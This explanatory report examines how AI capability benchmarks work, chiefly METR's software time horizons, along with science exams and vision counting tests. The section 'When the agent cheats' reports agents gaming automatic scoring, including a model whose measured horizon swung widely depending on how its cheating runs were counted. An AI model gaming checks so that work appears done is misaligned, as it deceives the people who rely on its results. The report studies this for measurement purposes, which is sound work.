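One research task concerns phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules used as dyes. A model has to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in the ring affects the molecule's properties, and how chemists make the change. A sample answer earned half a point because it identified basic patterns in the molecule's magnetic resonance spectrum but did not properly explain them. It earned nothing for a key step in making the modified ring, although its general discussion of the chemistry was fluent.

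The drop from 77% to 25% does not mean that GPT-5.2 could do a quarter of scientists' research. An answer with six points counts as a complete failure, so the model may have got much of the science right in tasks it failed. OpenAI also discarded some tasks that its models could solve, which makes the remaining tasks harder than a random sample of research problems. GPT-5 marked all the answers, including GPT-5.2's, and a model may give higher marks to answers written in the style of its own family. OpenAI acknowledges that marking against a list of criteria is less objective than checking a final answer.

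OpenAI's announcement gives no score for human scientists on either part, so FrontierScience can't show whether models are better or worse than experts. It is more useful for comparing models over time. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists a later score of 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark, but Meta reported that score itself, and the list includes no other models.

By late 2026, several tests measured how well models do scientific work on a computer. Artificial Analysis runs CritPt v2, which has 70 research-level physics challenges and lets models write and run code. It also runs Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks based on research workflows in fields from the life sciences to engineering, with automatic tests for each result. A high score on either would be better evidence that a model can do computational research than any score on GPQA, but neither requires a model to handle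 a sample or an instrument.

### Evidence from actual research

Scientists have to choose questions worth asking, design ways to answer them, and decide whether a surprising result comes from a discovery or a faulty instrument, and GPQA doesn't test these skills. GPQA results show that models can recall specialised knowledge and reason with it in more fields than any one person can, which is useful to researchers who need to check an idea outside their own specialty. OpenAI limited its claim when it announced o1's result, writing that the model was better only at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

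The report's best laboratory example is protein design. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems have designed new proteins for medical use under high-level human guidance, and that researchers later validated the designs in a laboratory. This is stronger evidence than an exam score because a protein has to work outside the computer. But people set the goal and ran the experiments, so the example is evidence of AI's ability as a research assistant, not as an independent scientist. Bengio and colleagues also note that such advances often depend less on having the newest model than on combining models well with other tools. A reader would need to know how many designs failed, and how well scientists did without AI, to judge how much the system contributed.

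OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that researchers were using its models to search the literature and work through proofs, sometimes cutting days or weeks of work to hours. The claim is plausible, particularly given later developments in mathematics, but it comes from the company that sells the models. OpenAI added that scientists still relied on their own judgement to frame problems and validate results.

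A test that R&D World described in September 2026 gave AI agents much more independence, with a budget of $3,000 and six days each. The agents competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' feedback, and their papers received ratings of "reject" or "strong reject". Reviewers reject many papers by human scientists too, so a fair comparison would give human researchers the same budget and deadline. Still, the agents' main weakness was choosing what to investigate, which GPQA cannot measure because its writers have already chosen the question.

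## Measuring how long a software task AI can finish

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives several lengths for the software tasks that AI can complete because it reports METR's *time horizon* at different success rates. A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed at a given rate.

| Where the figure appears | Task length | Success rate |
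|---|---|---|
| Press release | "Multiple hours" | None given |
| List of key developments | About half an hour | 80% |
| Section on current capabilities | Just over two hours | 50% |
| Section on current capabilities | 25 minutes | 80% |

The last two rows match METR's August 2025 result for OpenAI's GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives that result as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. The half-hour figure is probably the same 25 minutes rounded up, or the result of a slightly newer model. The previous best at 80% was 20 minutes, so GPT-5 improved only slightly at that rate. The "multiple hours" in the press release refers to tasks on which an agent succeeds about half the time, which few readers would guess.

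A time horizon expresses how hard a task is by the hours a person would need to finish it. It is easy to mistake for the time an agent can keep working, which is how Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on the measure, describes it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks results for new models. METR also doesn't count many small jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

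### The tasks and the people who timed them

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

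One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

To time the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked from the same instructions as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other testers. METR's own staff timed the single-step tasks in a special web app, because the usual set-up added several seconds or more, which would have been too large an error for a two-second task.

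The length of a task is the *geometric mean* of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because one very slow tester affects it less and because it predicted the models' success better. They used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

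Each agent then attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR set a pass mark that represented human performance, so every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

### Fitting a curve to the results

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR summarises this decline with a *logistic curve*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

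Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply p falls as t grows. Kwa and colleagues write the same formula with logarithms. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is 50%. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match an agent's successes and failures, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

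Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 150 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, close to GPT-5's. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on a 150-minute task and 4 to 1 on a 25-minute task. Making the task six times shorter quadruples the odds, so 6^β = 4 and β is about 0.77. A four-hour task is 1.6 times as long as the 50% horizon, so the odds fall to 1.6^−0.77, or about 0.70 to 1, which is a 41% chance of success.

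The two horizons determine the rest of the curve only if the logistic shape is right. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that the success rate instead halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount. This would happen if an agent had the same chance of making an irrecoverable mistake in each minute of a task. The table compares the two shapes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 150 minutes.

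| Task length | Logistic curve | Constant half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 93% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 76% |
| 2.5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 41% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 11% |
| 16 hours | 19% | 1% |

In this example, the half-life curve misses the 80% horizon, so the logistic curve is the better choice. But the two curves are only eight percentage points apart at four hours, while at 16 hours one predicts success in a fifth of attempts and the other in almost none.

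Bengio and colleagues put success on four-hour tasks below 25%, well below the 41% in this example. METR's data suggest two likely reasons. The lower figure may come from an older model. METR measured a 50% horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and on a curve of the same steepness, an agent with that horizon would succeed at a quarter of four-hour tasks. The figure may also be an average over all tasks longer than four hours, many of them much longer. In either case, the 25% and the two-hour horizon would not be points on the same model's curve.

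To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues used a *bootstrap*. They drew a random sample of task families from their data, allowing repeats, then sampled tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. They then fitted the curve again. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results gave the confidence interval. For GPT-5 it ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so the estimate of "just over two hours" could be from about one hour to nearly five.

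Much of this uncertainty affects all models alike. If the suite's one-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. Comparisons between models and the trend over time are therefore more reliable than any one horizon.

### What 80% success means, and what 99% would mean

An 80% horizon of 25 minutes describes an agent's average success rate across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can vary. METR looked at GPT-5's attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

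Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent draws from METR's curve, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. A model that fails a task is therefore likely to fail it again, and a company will learn more about an agent's reliability on its own kind of work by trying the agent on that work than by relying on the published horizon.

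Many uses of software need far more than 80% reliability. In the example above, 99% reliability means odds of 99 to 1, which requires a task about 380 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 24 seconds long.

The 24-second estimate is weakly supported. METR's tasks of that length are multiple-choice questions and fill-in-the-blank exercises rather than small projects, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success between these and tasks that take over a minute. The shape of the curve also matters more at such a high success rate. A constant half-life would give a 99% horizon of a little over two minutes, more than five times as long.

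Faulty tasks also make high success rates hard to measure. If the scoring program is wrong on one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent cannot do better than 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more very short tasks, for which good human times are hard to get. Since the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, METR expects horizons at higher rates to grow at a similar pace. That seems reasonable, but a hospital or a bank cannot use that growth rate to work out how long a task it can safely hand over to AI today.

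### Time Horizon 1.1 and the models of 2026

On 29 January 2026, five days before the International AI Safety Report 2026 came out, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its task suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could pass them by cheating. The new suite has 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the same 66 short tasks.

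The new tasks changed the estimates for old models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With the new suite, Bengio and colleagues' figure of "just over two hours" would have been about three and a half hours. The new interval for GPT-5, 117 to 480 minutes, includes the old estimate, so the two results do not conflict. But readers comparing a 2025 horizon with a 2026 one should check that both come from the same suite.

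METR also changed the software it used to run the agents, which had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78.

Bengio and colleagues write that the length of software tasks AI can finish has doubled about every seven months, which is still METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. For models released since 2023, however, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite of tasks and 131 days on the new one. METR thinks part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of suite, because the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Even on the old suite, the recent doubling time was shorter than seven months, which affects any projection to 2030.

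On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a setting that discourages extreme values when software fits a curve. The correction lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Claude Opus 4.5's fell by much less, from 5.3 hours to about 4.9. Estimates near the top of the range depend heavily on such settings because there are few tasks of that length to fit the curve to.

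Metavert lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
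| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

By April 2026, the report's half-hour figure for the 80% horizon was too low by a factor of about six. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was longer than the 50% horizon METR had first measured for GPT-5 eight months earlier. Companies' internal models may also have been more capable than public ones. According to Metavert's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR judged that internal models probably had 80% horizons of three to four hours in February and March, when the best public figure was about an hour and a half.

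The table does not support a firm ranking of the models between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at a 50% success rate, but Gemini is ahead at 80%, and the intervals overlap at both rates. A company choosing between them for unsupervised work would have no reason to prefer Opus 4.6 because of its longer 50% horizon.

### Too few long tasks

METR reported Mythos Preview's result as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Passing most of them shows that a model's horizon is long, but estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half also requires failures, and the suite has hardly any harder tasks that the model could fail.

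The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain because METR timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

METR reports all this, and the wide intervals already reflect the shortage of long tasks. With the larger suite, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But the bootstrap treats each task's length as exactly known, so the intervals don't account for errors in the estimated times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives these guessed times as one reason not to take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate reached half that a few weeks later.

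### Whose hours the horizon counts

The people METR timed were skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this unfamiliarity matters on a few real issues from METR's own code. One issue took a maintainer of the code five minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's work still needed changes before METR could use it. Overall, contractors were 5 to 18 times slower.

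If that ratio held generally, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of work for someone who knows the code. This conversion is rough because the ratio comes from a handful of issues in one codebase. METR replies that a horizon should be compared with what a new hire or a freelancer could do, and in the same experiment the agents' success was in line with the contractors' times. That is a fair defence of the measure, but it also means that an employer can't treat a two-hour horizon as two hours of an experienced employee's work.

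Counting only the successful human attempts introduces an error in the other direction, making the models look weaker than they are. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If most people fail a task and the few who succeed take an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

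Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human testers, who could spend up to eight hours on a task. It was about an hour and a half, shorter than GPT-5's, but the researchers think this is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged testers to give up early and move on to a task where they could earn more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 had overtaken professional programmers. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a typical professional would reliably finish the same tasks in two hours.

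ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times affect the trend much less than the horizons themselves. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task length, however, would also distort the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, the long tasks would look too short.

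Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with using human time as a scale. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine this relationship and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did.

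The way people were timed may explain part of this. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of their testers and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time makes a task longer without making it harder for an AI.

The report's headline is that the length of task AI can finish with 80% success grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. Nearly all of that growth lies in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in task length. The 50% horizon grew from 18 minutes to over two hours in roughly the same period, and this is better evidence of progress because most of the growth lies above the flat stretch.

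Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that AI has improved exponentially on this suite. When they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled it, without converting it to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. Their criticism concerns how meaningful a given number of minutes is, particularly for models from before 2025.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks differ from most real jobs. They come with clear instructions, and a program can score them. The agent does not have to deal with other people or agents, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and its environment changes little while it works.

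Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the environment kept changing. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of equal length, but improved at about the same rate on both. Every task in the suite had automatic scoring, which excludes really messy work, so the comparison only covers the tidier end of the range. METR has since found that agents' results are substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program scores it.

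Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is enormous. Naam compared horizons at 80% success with what OpenAI and Google reported from real work inside their companies, and found that the horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. But METR had not measured those horizons. Other people estimated them for newer models by converting scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The comparison is a good reason not to use such conversions to predict what an agent will do in an office, but a weaker reason to reject METR's own measurements.

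Time horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The report was therefore right to limit its half-hour figure to software. *METR Time Horizons*, the essay on the causes of fast growth, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and it also limits this estimate to software.

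### When the agent cheats

Automatic scoring also allows reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for it in the agents' attempts, and several people review suspicious attempts before the results go into the analysis.

According to Metavert, the *Frontier Risk Report* found that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. If 16% of the successes of the agent in the earlier example were illegitimate at every task length, its true success rate at 150 minutes would be 42% instead of 50%, and its 50% horizon would fall by about 39%, from 150 minutes to 91. This error is meaningful but smaller than the uncertainty from having so few long tasks.

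For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the problem was far worse. Metavert reports that METR published three results in June 2026, depending on how it treated the attempts in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | About 71 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The lowest figure is the most useful to someone who wants the work done, because a cheating agent has not done it. It may still understate what the model can do, since an agent that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly had no shortcut been available. Excluding cheating attempts overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it cannot otherwise do, because those failures disappear from the data.

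### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update introduces more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite.

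The length of software tasks that AI can finish has kept growing, for tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably the length at which models succeed half the time, like METR's earlier headline figures, so the length at which they succeed 80% of the time is probably much shorter. Even so, it outdates the Safety Report's statement that AI cannot carry out multi-day projects independently, at least for well-specified software work and about half the time.

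The open-ended tasks went much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. (Newsroom America also gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart, but Kwa and colleagues found seven.)

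The models' zero for test design would be more informative alongside the share of human proposals that METR's staff find useful, since most first ideas for a test are probably poor, whoever has them. Still, the task is close to what METR's researchers do every day, and a longer time limit or a better scoring program would not have made the models' designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models did poorly on them.

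## Testing whether AI can count objects and reason about space

Nearly all the tests discussed so far give a model its task as text. Bengio and colleagues describe weaker results with pictures, writing that models often do poorly on spatial reasoning tasks "such as basic counting of objects in a scene". They cite two studies (references 143 and 144). Both found real failures, but neither measured how well the leading models of late 2025 count ordinary objects in a photograph.

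### What the two cited studies tested

*Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) tested models with multiple-choice questions about four kinds of picture. Models had to work out, for example, which shop lies southwest of another on a map of named shops, how many right turns a marked path takes through a maze, or how many cells contain a rabbit in a five-by-five grid of animals. The fourth kind was real photographs, with questions about counting and position.

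Each question also had a text version that contained enough information to answer it. The table shows how the leading companies' models scored on the three artificial tasks.

| Model | Version | Maps | Mazes | Grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Image | 62% | 41% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 62% | 35% | 99% |
| GPT-4V | Image | 24% | 26% | 67% |
| GPT-4V | Text | 56% | 32% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Image | 35% | 16% | 46% |
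| Claude 3 Opus | Text | 62% | 28% | 96% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Image | 26% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Text | 45% | 22% | 62% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the maps and grids and about 33% on the mazes, where one of the three questions is yes-or-no. Counting was harder than finding a position, at least for smaller models. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B named the animal in the top-left corner of a grid 69% of the time, but counted a given animal correctly only 28% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe people as "near-perfect" on the artificial tasks, but this is not a measured score.

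In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar pictures, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. The five main models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers later added others, including GPT-5.

| Altered picture | Average of the five models | GPT-5 |
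|---|---|---|
| Animal with an extra leg | 2% | 5% |
| Car or shoe logo | 6% | 15% |
| Flag with a star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 26% |
| Chess or xiangqi (Chinese chess) starting position with a piece removed or replaced | 26% | 85% |
| Game board with a row or column added or removed | 2% | 18% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 51% | 48% |
| Patterned grid with one odd cell | 22% | 18% |
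| Average | 17% | 31% |

The optical illusions are yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. Without the illusions, the averages drop to 11% for the five models and 28% for GPT-5. All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures, but that doesn't show they can count, because a model can give the usual number, such as four legs for a dog, without using the picture.

The human baseline covers only the animals. Among 78 participants, those who saw a picture for two seconds counted the legs of altered animals correctly 94% of the time, and those who saw it for a fifth of a second did so 50% of the time. The pictures were therefore clear enough to count from. The study is good evidence that models overlook changes to familiar things, but it provides little evidence of how well they would count loose objects, such as screws in a tray.

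### How a picture becomes tokens

A *vision-language model* takes both images and text as input. In a common design, software first resizes the image and cuts it into small squares called *patches*. An image 384 pixels on each side, cut into 16-pixel patches, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A *vision encoder* turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes its content and, after several layers of processing, some of its surroundings. A *projection* layer converts these lists into *image tokens*, which have the same form the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image tokens together with the question.

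LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that Vo and colleagues examined, works this way. Its encoder produces lists of 1,152 numbers, which its projection shortens to 896. Companies rarely publish such details for their leading models, some of which may mix images and text earlier in the process.

This process doesn't necessarily produce a list of objects. A large dog covers many patches, while several distant birds may share one, so to count exactly, the model has to work out which patches show the same object and keep a running total. Resizing can also remove objects. If software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 384, a bird ten pixels wide becomes about one pixel wide.

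Overlap makes the grouping harder, because a thin edge inside a patch may be the only sign of where one coin ends and another begins. Information about position can be better preserved, since encoders usually mark where each patch came from, but the model still has to compare patches to tell whether one object is left of another. Changes of viewpoint are harder still, because the picture is flat and the model has to infer depth, reconstruct the scene's layout and work out how it would look from somewhere else.

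Wang and colleagues suspect that models translate images into language and then reason only in language. This would explain many of their errors, because words describe exact shapes and distances poorly. The researchers' experiments are consistent with the idea but don't test it directly.

### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

A model that miscounts may have missed the detail, answered from expectation, or seen the scene correctly and reasoned badly about it.

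To check whether detail was missing, Vo and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, on the numbers inside LLaVA-OneVision-S. The probe told four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95% of the time using the vision encoder's output, and 89% of the time using the last layer of the language model. The complete model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The information about the extra leg had reached the language model, which failed to use it.

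The probe learned from about 5,600 pictures made with an image generator, so it may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the legs. Enlarging the picture is a cruder test that doesn't require access to a model's internals. When the researchers enlarged their images from 384 to 1,152 pixels wide, the five main models' average accuracy rose only from 15% to 18%, which also suggests that fine detail was not the main problem.

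An experimenter can test whether a model relies on expectation by leaving the object unchanged and making the expected answer more prominent. Printing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above the altered logo, lowered average accuracy from 17% to 13%. Naming the subject in the question lowered o4-mini's score on the chess positions from 44% to 16%. The objects to count were the same each time, so poor visual perception can't explain these drops. About 76% of all answers to the altered pictures were the ones a person would expect for the original.

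Cropping out the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38%, which the researchers take as further evidence that the models answer from what they expect to see. This evidence is weaker, because cropping an animal to its legs also makes the legs a larger part of the picture.

Expectation also doesn't fully explain the errors. LLaVA-OneVision-S could tell four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time, even though people have no usual number of rectangles to expect in a picture. In another experiment, the researchers showed o4-mini labelled examples and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but only 8% of its answers were right, so it mostly replaced one wrong number with another. GPT-4.1 was right 61% of the time with the same help, though it might have guessed "five" from the hint without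 counting.

The text versions in the 2024 study help to identify bad reasoning. A model that answers correctly once it has an accurate description probably misread the image, while the reasoning is probably at fault if it still fails. Claude 3 Opus rose from 46% to 96% on the grids with the text version, so reading the image was its main difficulty there. GPT-4o scored 62% on both versions of the maps, which suggests that it struggled with the spatial relations. The comparison is imperfect because the text maps list only some pairs of places, so the model has to combine several statements to answer a question that a person could answer by glancing at the picture.

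### A test that a reader could run

1. Make new pictures with a short program, so that the exact count is known and the pictures can't have been in the training data.
2. Change one thing at a time: the number of objects, how much they overlap, and whether they lie in rows, in clusters or at random. *CAPTURe* (2025) used this method for hidden objects. Covering part of a scene raised models' error by about six percentage points on real images, while people's error on the covered scenes was under 4%. Mixed objects deserve their own set of pictures, since *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found particular trouble with several types of object in one image.
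3. Add pairs of tests that separate the causes, such as a normal and an enlarged picture, a familiar object and a plain shape, or a picture and a written description.
4. Use the same wording every time and start a new conversation for each picture. *HoloCount* (2026) gives models only the image and a plain question, without examples or instructions to reason step by step. Run tests with and without image tools separately.
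5. Record exact matches, the average size of the error, the largest error, how often the model gives the expected answer, and how often it declines to answer.
6. Give the same pictures to several people and record how long they look.

The wording of a question can greatly affect scores. Vo and colleagues tested two open models from the Molmo family, which can mark objects by giving their coordinates. The models averaged 29% when asked "how many" and 45% when asked to "count", which made them mark objects more often. Extra pictures are usually more useful than repeated runs on the same ones, because models often repeat their answers. In five runs, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer to a question about 93% of the time.

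Refusals can distort a ranking. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), a test of counting in videos, LLaVA-Video-72B answered 69% of the questions and got 14% of all the questions exactly right, or about 20% of those it answered. NVILA-8B answered every question and got under 7% right.

**The numbers in this table are invented** to show how to read the results. With an assumed 100 pictures per row, the standard error is at most five percentage points.

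| Invented test | Model, exact | Model, average error | People, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 separate coins | 99% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 24 separate coins | 82% | 0.3 | 95% |
| 24 overlapping coins | 46% | 1.9 | 90% |
| The same overlapping coins, enlarged | 71% | 0.6 | 93% |
| Beetle with 7 legs | 12% | 0.9 | 97% |
| 7 bars arranged like the beetle's legs | 94% | 0.1 | 98% |
| Coins left of a cup, seen from across the table | 41% | 1.6 | 92% |
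| The same question with a written list of positions | 44% | 1.5 | 90% |

This imaginary model counts a few separate objects almost perfectly. It does much better on overlapping coins when they are enlarged, so much of its failure there comes from missed detail. It can count seven bars but fails to count the legs on a seven-legged beetle. If most of its wrong answers for the beetle are "six", the likely cause is that it expects beetles to have six legs. A written list of the objects' positions hardly helps it work out the view from across the table, so it probably can't handle the change of viewpoint.

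The average error shows how far off the model's counts are, which the share of exact matches does not. On the beetle, the model is nearly always wrong, but usually only by one. An error of one could be harmless in an estimate of crowd size but serious in a count of surgical instruments.

### What zooming, code and pointing change

Vo and colleagues also tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could crop and enlarge pictures or analyse them with Python code. It scored 25%, compared with 23% without tools on pictures of the same size. The gain was small partly because it used the tools on only 30% of the questions.

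When the model used tools, it was right 52% of the time. But it chose when to use them and may have chosen questions on which they worked well, so using them every time might not raise its score to 52%. On the animal questions, it used tools 40% of the time and got only 8% of those questions right. Zooming in helps little if the model then answers from prior knowledge rather than from the image.

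Marking each object made more difference. When Molmo-72B marked the legs one by one, it counted them correctly 90% of the time. Moondream-2B, a tiny model that always counted by marking, scored 74% on the same task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero. But Moondream scored zero on the patterned grids, so marking helps only if the model can find the right things to mark. Telling the general-purpose models to locate each leg before counting raised their average only from 2.1% to 2.8%, so they apparently needed training in how to do it.

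The way a model gives its answer still mattered in 2026. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) compared several set-ups and recorded objects counted twice, counted objects that weren't there, and tool calls. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the dots exactly right in 58% to 80% of pictures, depending on the set-up, and its average error ranged from 0.3 to 7.1 dots. Gemini 3.1 Pro was exactly right in 96% to 100% of pictures. A company that plans to use a model for counting should therefore test its whole set-up.

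### Which failures remain in late 2026

The simplest counting failures have largely disappeared in at least one leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but crowded photographs are still difficult. On FSC-147, a collection of photographs with many similar objects, Gemini counted about 50% exactly right and was off by three or four objects on average. Claude Sonnet 5 got 21% to 25% right.

General-purpose models now compare well with programs built for counting. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (September 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by 4.4 objects on average, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.7 and GPT-5.4 by 8.6, compared with 16.7 for the specialist program CountGD++. In *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's average error was about half that of GeCo, another specialist program.

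The September study also reports the *root mean square error*, which gives large errors more weight by squaring each error before averaging. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Gemini 3.5 Flash on this measure (19.9 against 23.7), although Claude's average error was higher. Gemini must have made some very large errors that outweighed its advantage on typical pictures.

Models count less accurately in video. *CountVideoBench* uses one kind of object that doesn't move, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number only 28% of the time and GPT-5.4 26%.

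The clearest evidence about the newest models comes from scenes with mirrors and glass. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models and five people on 4,595 questions about 546 real photographs. One scene shows a cat and its reflection along with three other cats, one of them visible only in a mirror, so there are four cats but five appearances of a cat. The questions cover the number of cats, appearances and reflections, and the number of cats that appear both directly and in a mirror.

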